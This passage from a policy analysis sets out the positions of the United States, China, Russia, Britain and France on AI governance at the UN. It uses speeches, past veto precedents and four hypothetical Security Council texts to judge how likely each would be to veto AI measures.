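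The Center on International Cooperation writes that the United States and China answered France's case in September 2026 "from opposite positions". This is a fair description of their views on the UN's role, but they are much closer on supranational oversight, because neither has offered to let anyone overrule it. Fu's speech of November 2026 does not change this. Xinhua reported that he described AI and unmanned systems as possible tools for peace and possible drivers of escalation, and asked all states to cooperate.

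### Russia

In 2023, only Russia among the five explicitly rejected supranational oversight. "We are opposed to establishing supranational oversight bodies for AI," Polyanskiy said, and he also rejected the "extraterritorial imposition of norms". Taken literally, the second objection would cover American sanctions and the European Union's AI regulation, which applies to foreign companies that sell in Europe.

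He did not oppose regulation itself. He said that governments had always lagged behind private technology companies, that "that trend must be reversed", and that any rules the industry made for itself had to comply with national law. His example of Russia's own contribution, a code of ethics by the big Russian technology companies, fits this position badly because, as he told the Council, the code creates no legal obligations.

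Vasily Nebenzia, Russia's ambassador, explained the distrust more fully in December 2024. He argued that the United States helps to write international rules and then exempts itself, citing world trade and climate policy. On AI, he pointed out that the American resolution in the General Assembly had promised a "non-discriminatory business environment", yet days before the meeting Washington had blacklisted four more Russian technology companies. He named one of them, NtechLab, which makes facial recognition software. He did not mention that Blinken had just accused repressive governments of using AI surveillance against journalists and dissidents. Even so, many states outside the West would recognise his wider point about rules and exemptions.

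Russia therefore supports the UN's coordinating role as, in Nebenzia's words, "a counterweight to the various non-inclusive formats with politicized agendas". The Russian speaker in 2025 listed these formats, including the AI summits at Bletchley, Seoul and Paris. The speaker also questioned the idea of "responsible" AI, arguing that a small group of countries would end up deciding which uses were responsible. So Russia is wary even of shared principles when others have drafted them. In September 2026 Repkin again called for national control over AI and consensus between governments, and repeated that the Council was the wrong venue.

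Moscow and Washington thus arrive at much the same place on supranational oversight, and both appeal to sovereignty. Their reasons have little in common:

- Kratsios fears that an international body would hold back the companies that lead the field, most of them American. Russian speakers fear that the leading countries would run such a body and write their advantage into its rules.
- The Americans want lighter regulation at home as well. Russia wants governments to take the lead over companies.
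- In 2025 Kratsios offered other countries sovereignty built on American technology. Nebenzia had told members that having its own up-to-date AI was a key condition of any country's technological sovereignty.
- Kratsios treated existential risk as a distraction. Speaking soon after him, the Russian representative warned that a race for AI without enough attention to safety could pose "an existential risk to humanity's future".

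These differences matter even for proposals that stop short of a regulator. Russia might accept a slow, consensus-based UN process, but the United States suspects that such a process would start a drift toward a regulator. The United States would probably prefer a fast arrangement between a few leading countries, which Russia would see as the kind of club it complains about.

### The United Kingdom

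Cleverly told the first meeting that Britain's vision rested on "four irreducible principles". AI should be open, by which he meant it should support freedom and democracy; responsible, or consistent with the rule of law and human rights; secure, meaning safe and predictable by design; and resilient, so that the public can trust it and critical systems are protected. China and Russia could accept the last two without much trouble, but the first would be harder for them to accept.

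He wanted to "shape the global governance of transformative technologies" but proposed no new body to do so. He named about ten existing bodies and processes, from UNESCO to the Group of Seven, and announced the first global summit on AI safety, which Britain held that autumn. He treated the UN as one partner among many, whereas China wants it at the centre.

Kariuki kept to that approach in his December 2024 speech, *AI presents significant opportunities to support international peace and security*. The speech was fairly optimistic, and only a small part of it was about risk. He recalled that Britain was among the first to sign the Council of Europe's convention on AI and human rights. He also reported £58 million for responsible AI research in six African countries, and a British paper on AI in peacekeeping that the UN had requested.

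David Lammy, the deputy prime minister, was far more alarmed nine months later. He said that superintelligence was "on the horizon" and that the risk of deeper instability was immense. Yet his remedy was "resilience", by which he meant learning to use the tools and embedding them safely in society. He pointed to two institutions that produce evidence about what AI can do but cannot order a company to stop. One is Britain's AI Security Institute, which he said had more dedicated researchers than any other, and the other is the international report on AI safety that Bengio chairs, whose secretariat is in Britain.

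In September 2026 Foreign Secretary Miliband concentrated on transparency from AI companies and on incidents. This continues the British preference for measurement but puts more of the burden on the firms. It also brings Britain closer than the other four permanent members to what that day's briefers had asked for. But the strength of a request for transparency depends on the law behind it, and the leading American companies are subject first to a government that is sceptical of international rules.

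### France

In 2023 France presented AI largely as a tool for the UN. Its ambassador, Nicolas de Rivière, was convinced that it could play a "decisive role in maintaining peace", for instance by protecting peacekeepers and civilians. The risk that most concerned him was disinformation, and he cited campaigns in Mali and the Central African Republic and around Russia's war against Ukraine. He called the UN an "irreplaceable framework" but left standards to be set later.

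France's speaker in December 2024 worried that many separate attempts to regulate AI would produce "competition between rival and divergent models". He hoped the Paris summit two months later would help create a common framework. He also suggested practical work for the Council, such as using AI to monitor compliance with sanctions. In 2025 France asked for a "common governance architecture" based on international law and human rights, and said the Council should contribute where it could add something within its mandate. By September 2026 Barrot, in the chair, was calling for common rules and a global mechanism.

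These steps are small, but together they take France a long way from peacekeeping tools. Of the five, it now seems the most open to a strong international arrangement. Because it belongs to the EU, France is the only permanent member already subject to an AI regulation that it cannot veto or repeal alone, and its speaker presented this to the Council as an achievement in 2025. Still, "mechanism" could mean a reporting system or an inspectorate, and accepting rules from the EU, where France has a large say, is easier than accepting them from a body that includes its rivals.

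### The latest positions

The table gives each state's most recent position, with the year where it dates from before 2026.

| State | Shared principles | Common testing and incident reporting | UN coordinating role | Supranational oversight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Relies on standards in American law (2025) | Narrow deal with China on incidents, outside the Council | Accepts dialogue, but not a drift toward global governance | Rejects it |
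| China | Supports AI "for good", with room for national systems (2023) | Wants emergency response across borders and better aligned technical standards | Wants the UN as main channel | Has not proposed it; wants broad consensus |
| Russia | Only if all states negotiate them as equals (2025) | Developers should assess risks regularly (2023) | Supports it, but outside the Council | Opposes it by name (2023) |
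| United Kingdom | Open, responsible, secure and resilient AI (2023) | Wants company transparency and attention to incidents | One partner among many (2023) | Has not proposed it |
| France | Wants common rules, based on human rights (2025) | Convened the meeting at which all four briefers asked for better incident reporting | Wants a common architecture (2025) and a global mechanism | Lives under it in the EU; has not spelled out a global version |

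## What the statements suggest about a veto on AI

As of early December 2026, the Security Council has not voted on a draft resolution about AI, and none seems to have circulated. Members often show each other drafts in private and then drop them, so an unreported one may exist. Any claim about how a permanent member would use its veto on AI is therefore an inference from speeches and from votes on other subjects.

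### From a speech to a veto

Predicting a veto from a speech takes three steps:

1. A state objects to a certain kind of measure.
2. A draft contains that measure.
3. The state would rather defeat the draft than abstain.

A speech is decent evidence of what a government dislikes at the time, but it does not bind the government. Blinken and Kratsios spoke for the United States nine months apart, and the Stimson Center noted the change of tone. Russia's and China's positions have changed less, so their speeches are a better guide. Even a firm speech can mislead about what a government will accept in private. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed that the two countries notify each other of AI incidents, in the same week that Trump denounced global control of AI at the UN.

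It is harder to know whether a draft would contain what a state objects to. Speakers object to "global governance" or "supranational oversight", but a sponsor who wants a text to pass will avoid those words and cut clauses that draw objections.

The sponsor's identity also matters. In late November 2026 a General Assembly committee approved a Russian draft on AI governance, which affirmed the UN's role in discussing non-military uses. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026) reports 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions, after objections from the United States and the European Union. Kommersant's *Зампостпреда при ООН: Россия добилась принятия резолюции по ИИ* (2026) reports 42 abstentions and names Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua as co-sponsors. Two months earlier, France, an EU member, had asked for common AI rules within the UN. The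 EU may have disliked particular clauses, but the list of sponsors probably also made it less willing to support the draft.

The hardest thing to infer from the statements is whether a state would veto a resolution or abstain. Britain and France last cast a veto in December 1989, so in practice the question concerns China, Russia and the United States. Nearly all recent American vetoes have been about Israel and the Palestinians, so they are a poor guide to votes on AI. China often abstains on texts it dislikes. Russia vetoes more readily, but it abstained on a small arms resolution in 2013 and, with China, on another in 2015 that passed with exactly nine votes, the minimum required. A veto has also become slightly more embarrassing since 2022, because the General Assembly now meets to debate each one.

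We can infer little from the absence of a draft. Perhaps no member wants a resolution on AI, or perhaps possible sponsors expect a veto. A text can also be abandoned before any vote, as Estonia's was on cyber security. According to Security Council Report, Estonia consulted members one by one on a draft presidential statement after an open debate in June 2021, then dropped it. Members generally supported its aims but disagreed about how international law applies in cyberspace, and some feared that a Council text would pre-empt the General Assembly.

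### Four precedents

| Text | Result | Main objections |
|---|---|---|
| Resolution 1540 on weapons of mass destruction and non-state actors, 28 April 2004 | Passed 15–0 | Pakistan, among others, doubted that the Council should legislate for all states; China opposed a reference to intercepting shipments, which the sponsors dropped |
| Draft on climate and security, 13 December 2021 | 12 in favour; Russia and India against; China abstained | Russia said the draft would turn a scientific and economic issue into a political one and assumed a general link between climate and conflict |
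| Draft on weapons in outer space, 24 April 2024 | 13 in favour; Russia against; China abstained | Russia said the draft was a political ploy and should have covered all weapons in space, not only weapons of mass destruction |
| Presidential statement on scientific developments, 21 October 2024 | All fifteen members agreed | Members removed most of the practical commitments |

Russia's veto of the climate draft is the closest match for what it says about AI. In 2023 Polyanskiy complained that nobody had shown an organic link between AI and peace, which is almost the same argument Russia made against the climate draft. Russia vetoed that draft, by Ireland and Niger, even though it had more than 110 co-sponsors and made the fairly mild request that the Secretary-General report within two years. But India also voted against the draft, which gave Russia some political cover, and Russia has since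 said that it does not object in principle to studying AI's effects on peace.

Russia's veto of the space resolution shows that a state may block a text even when it already accepts the rule in it. The American and Japanese draft mostly restated a ban on nuclear weapons in orbit that has bound Russia since 1967. But the United States had recently accused Russia of developing a nuclear weapon to destroy satellites, which Russia denied, and Russia treated the draft as an extension of that accusation.

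Resolution 1540 passed when agreement in the Council was easier to reach. The permanent five negotiated it among themselves for months, Russia co-sponsored it, and it targeted groups that no government wanted to defend.

The 2024 statement shows what members will give up to reach agreement. According to a study by Security Council Report, earlier drafts encouraged the Secretary-General to cover scientific advances in his reports on situations before the Council, and mentioned expert advice and partnerships with scientists. Members removed all of this. They also dropped a reference to the need to "anticipate" the effects of science, leaving a promise to take them into account. The study does not say who objected to the reporting clause, so it would be wrong to attribute the objection to Russia.

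### Hypothetical text 1: a presidential statement on human control of nuclear weapons

If a presidency proposed a statement that the decision to use nuclear weapons must always be made by people, any of the fifteen members could block it, although this would not strictly be a veto.

Four of the five permanent members have already said that humans should keep control over the use of nuclear weapons. The United States, Britain and France committed themselves in 2022 to keeping people in control of actions critical to decisions about using them, and Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in November 2024 that humans should control the decision to use them. Russia does not seem to have made a comparable pledge.

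Russia also has a ground for refusing. RAPSI reports that Repkin called human control the main way to reduce AI's risks but said that states work out the specific forms of that control at national level. His examples mostly concerned weapons in the field, such as limits on a system's types of target or area of operation. In November 2024, Russia and North Korea cast the only votes against a General Assembly committee's draft resolution on military AI, which affirmed that international law applies to such AI.

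Russia would give up little by making the promise, and in January 2022 all five permanent members jointly stated that nobody can win a nuclear war. But it is unclear whether Trump would stand by Biden's commitment. The odds of agreement are close to even and would depend heavily on the wording. A sentence about the decision to launch would be far easier to agree on than one that also covered early-warning systems.

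### Hypothetical text 2: a resolution asking for regular reports on AI

A draft resolution might ask the Secretary-General to report every year on how AI affects international peace. Its sponsor could argue that a request for a report is procedural, but members would probably treat the resolution as substantive, which would allow a permanent member to veto it.

The idea of regular reporting has support. Slovenia asked for regular briefings by the Secretary-General in 2025, and Mozambique had wanted regular briefings and reports on scientific advances in general. Russia made the clearest objection on record, although it was speaking about cyber security. It opposed regular Council meetings to raise awareness of the subject, and said that until investigators could establish who was behind an attack, discussion might become "another exchange of unsubstantiated allegations". China called ransomware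 attacks on hospitals "highly specialized and technical" and preferred to discuss them in other forums. The United States might see a yearly report as the start of the drift that Kratsios warned about.

Russia seems more likely than not to veto a resolution requesting reports on AI in general, judging by its speeches and its climate vote. A narrower request, such as for a paragraph on AI in existing reports on peacekeeping missions, would have a better chance. Members refused something almost as modest in 2024, but that text needed all fifteen to agree, whereas a resolution can pass even if some members abstain.

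### Hypothetical text 3: a resolution against AI-made biological weapons

This resolution would oblige states to stop non-state actors from using AI to make biological weapons. It would be binding under Chapter VII, and any permanent member could veto it. In September 2025, Morocco suggested that the Council consider an approach like resolution 1540 for AI in the hands of terrorists and other non-state actors. A year later, Amodei asked the Council for a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons.

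None of the five permanent members has objected to that aim. China named terrorist misuse of AI as a threat to peace in 2023. Trump told the General Assembly in September 2025 that his administration would lead an effort to enforce the Biological Weapons Convention using an AI verification system. Of the four hypothetical texts, this one is the most likely to become a binding rule.

However, a text mild enough for everyone to accept might add very little. Resolution 1540 already requires states to forbid non-state actors to develop biological weapons, whatever tools they use. A new resolution would matter if it made governments regulate the models themselves, for example by requiring companies to test them for biological risks or to restrict access to dangerous ones. That would bring back the disputes over regulation and trade. Roytburg quotes Pakistan's warning to the Council that safety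 measures "must not become instruments of denial of technology". China has made much the same complaint about export controls, and the United States might not accept new duties for its companies.

Biological weapons are also a source of tension between Russia and the West. In November 2022 Russia asked the Council to investigate alleged American military biological work in Ukraine. Only China voted with it, and the three Western permanent members voted against. A simple ban would probably escape a veto, but that is much less certain for a resolution with obligations to test or restrict models.

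### Hypothetical text 4: an inspectorate for frontier AI

A permanent member could also veto a draft resolution that created an inspectorate with the right to enter the laboratories where companies train the most capable models. The Council has created inspectorates before, most famously for Iraq in 1991, but Iraq had just lost a war and had no veto. Most of the leading AI laboratories are in the United States and China, which both have vetoes.

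Two permanent members have explicitly rejected this kind of measure. Russia opposed supranational oversight bodies in 2023, and the United States rejected centralised international control in 2025. CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals* reports that the Trump administration also complained in its AI Action Plan that many international efforts favour "burdensome regulations" and are open to growing Chinese influence. China has not explicitly rejected an inspectorate, but it has never offered to admit inspectors.

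An American or Russian veto is about as predictable as anything the Council does, if both governments keep their present policies. A sponsor would therefore be unlikely to force a vote except to embarrass them. Even the licensing of frontier AI that Bengio requested does not need an inspectorate, since each government could license the companies on its own territory.

### Agreements outside the Council

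States have also dealt with AI outside the Council, and some of this looks like a way to bypass it. The best example is the arrangement between the United States and China. Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York in the week of the Council's September 2026 meeting, and China's commerce ministry then said the two countries had held their first dialogue on AI. Bessent's proposal covered incidents related to national security. The Center on International Cooperation later referred to a narrow deal on incidents but did not give its terms. However, the Council was never the obvious place for such a deal, since Washington and Moscow also set up their crisis hotline in 1963 by direct agreement.

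No state has a veto over the General Assembly's scientific panel or Global Dialogue, but neither body can bind anyone. According to Security Council Report, the panel has 40 members, who serve in a personal capacity for three years, and it reports every year to the dialogue, which alternates between Geneva and New York. The Council can also draw on the panel's work, and Bengio briefed it on the panel's behalf in September 2026.

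France and Britain have each started their own initiatives. Six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November 2026, less than seven weeks after France had chaired the Council's meeting. The Next Web reports in "AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth" (November 2026) that the signatories promised both outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents. The United States and China did not sign. One advantage of the Call over a Council text is that companies can join it.

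Britain plans to use its 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of incidents and independent checks (UK Prime Minister's Office, "We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI", November 2026). All five permanent members of the Security Council belong to the G20, which works by consensus, so Russia or the United States could block a compact there too. Britain therefore cannot be doing this to escape the veto. It more likely chose the G20 because the presidency lasts a year, compared with a month on the Council, and because India and Brazil are permanent members of the G20 but not of the Council.

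### What analysts expect of the Council

Few analysts expect a resolution soon, but several think the Council can be useful without one. The Center on International Cooperation's *Aware but Unwired* (2026) argues that a dedicated body or agenda item on AI would need a consensus among the permanent five that does not exist. In principle, nine votes are enough to add an agenda item, though members may not want to face the political consequences of forcing one through.

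According to the same study, the Council's working methods may be poorly suited to the problem. The Council deals best with identifiable culprits, whereas AI-enabled attacks may involve private companies and systems that outsiders cannot easily examine. The study recommends regular briefings on AI, attention to AI in the Council's work on particular countries, and more use of expert panels to monitor violations. The Council made a small start on 2 September 2026, when it held an informal dialogue on practical uses of AI in preventing and resolving conflicts.

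Security Council Report is more hopeful, partly because of the Council's experience with small arms. The Council first debated them as a separate subject in 1999 but did not pass a general resolution on them until 2013. In the meantime, it dealt with them through arms embargoes and peacekeeping mandates. This is a good model for getting around a dispute about the Council's role, but fourteen years is a long time in a field that changes as quickly as AI.

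Specific incidents may be easier to discuss than AI in general. After exploding communication devices killed and injured people in Lebanon in September 2024, the Council held a formal meeting. Russia, despite its reservations about the Council discussing cyber security, encouraged Lebanon to use a UN directory of national contacts to clarify what had happened. But in March 2020, when Estonia, Britain and the United States raised a cyberattack on Georgia in a closed discussion and then publicly blamed Russian military intelligence, Russia denied the accusation and the Council took no action.

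The Stimson Center also thinks the Council could hold regular briefings, but that it would have to narrow its focus, because speakers in 2025 raised topics as different as autonomous weapons and online extremism. It asks whether the Council, which is known for slow decisions, can keep up with the technology.

Most of the steps these analysts recommend need no resolution, so no state can veto them. Expert panels are an exception, because the Council has to renew their mandates. In March 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the panel that monitored sanctions on North Korea, and the panel closed the following month.
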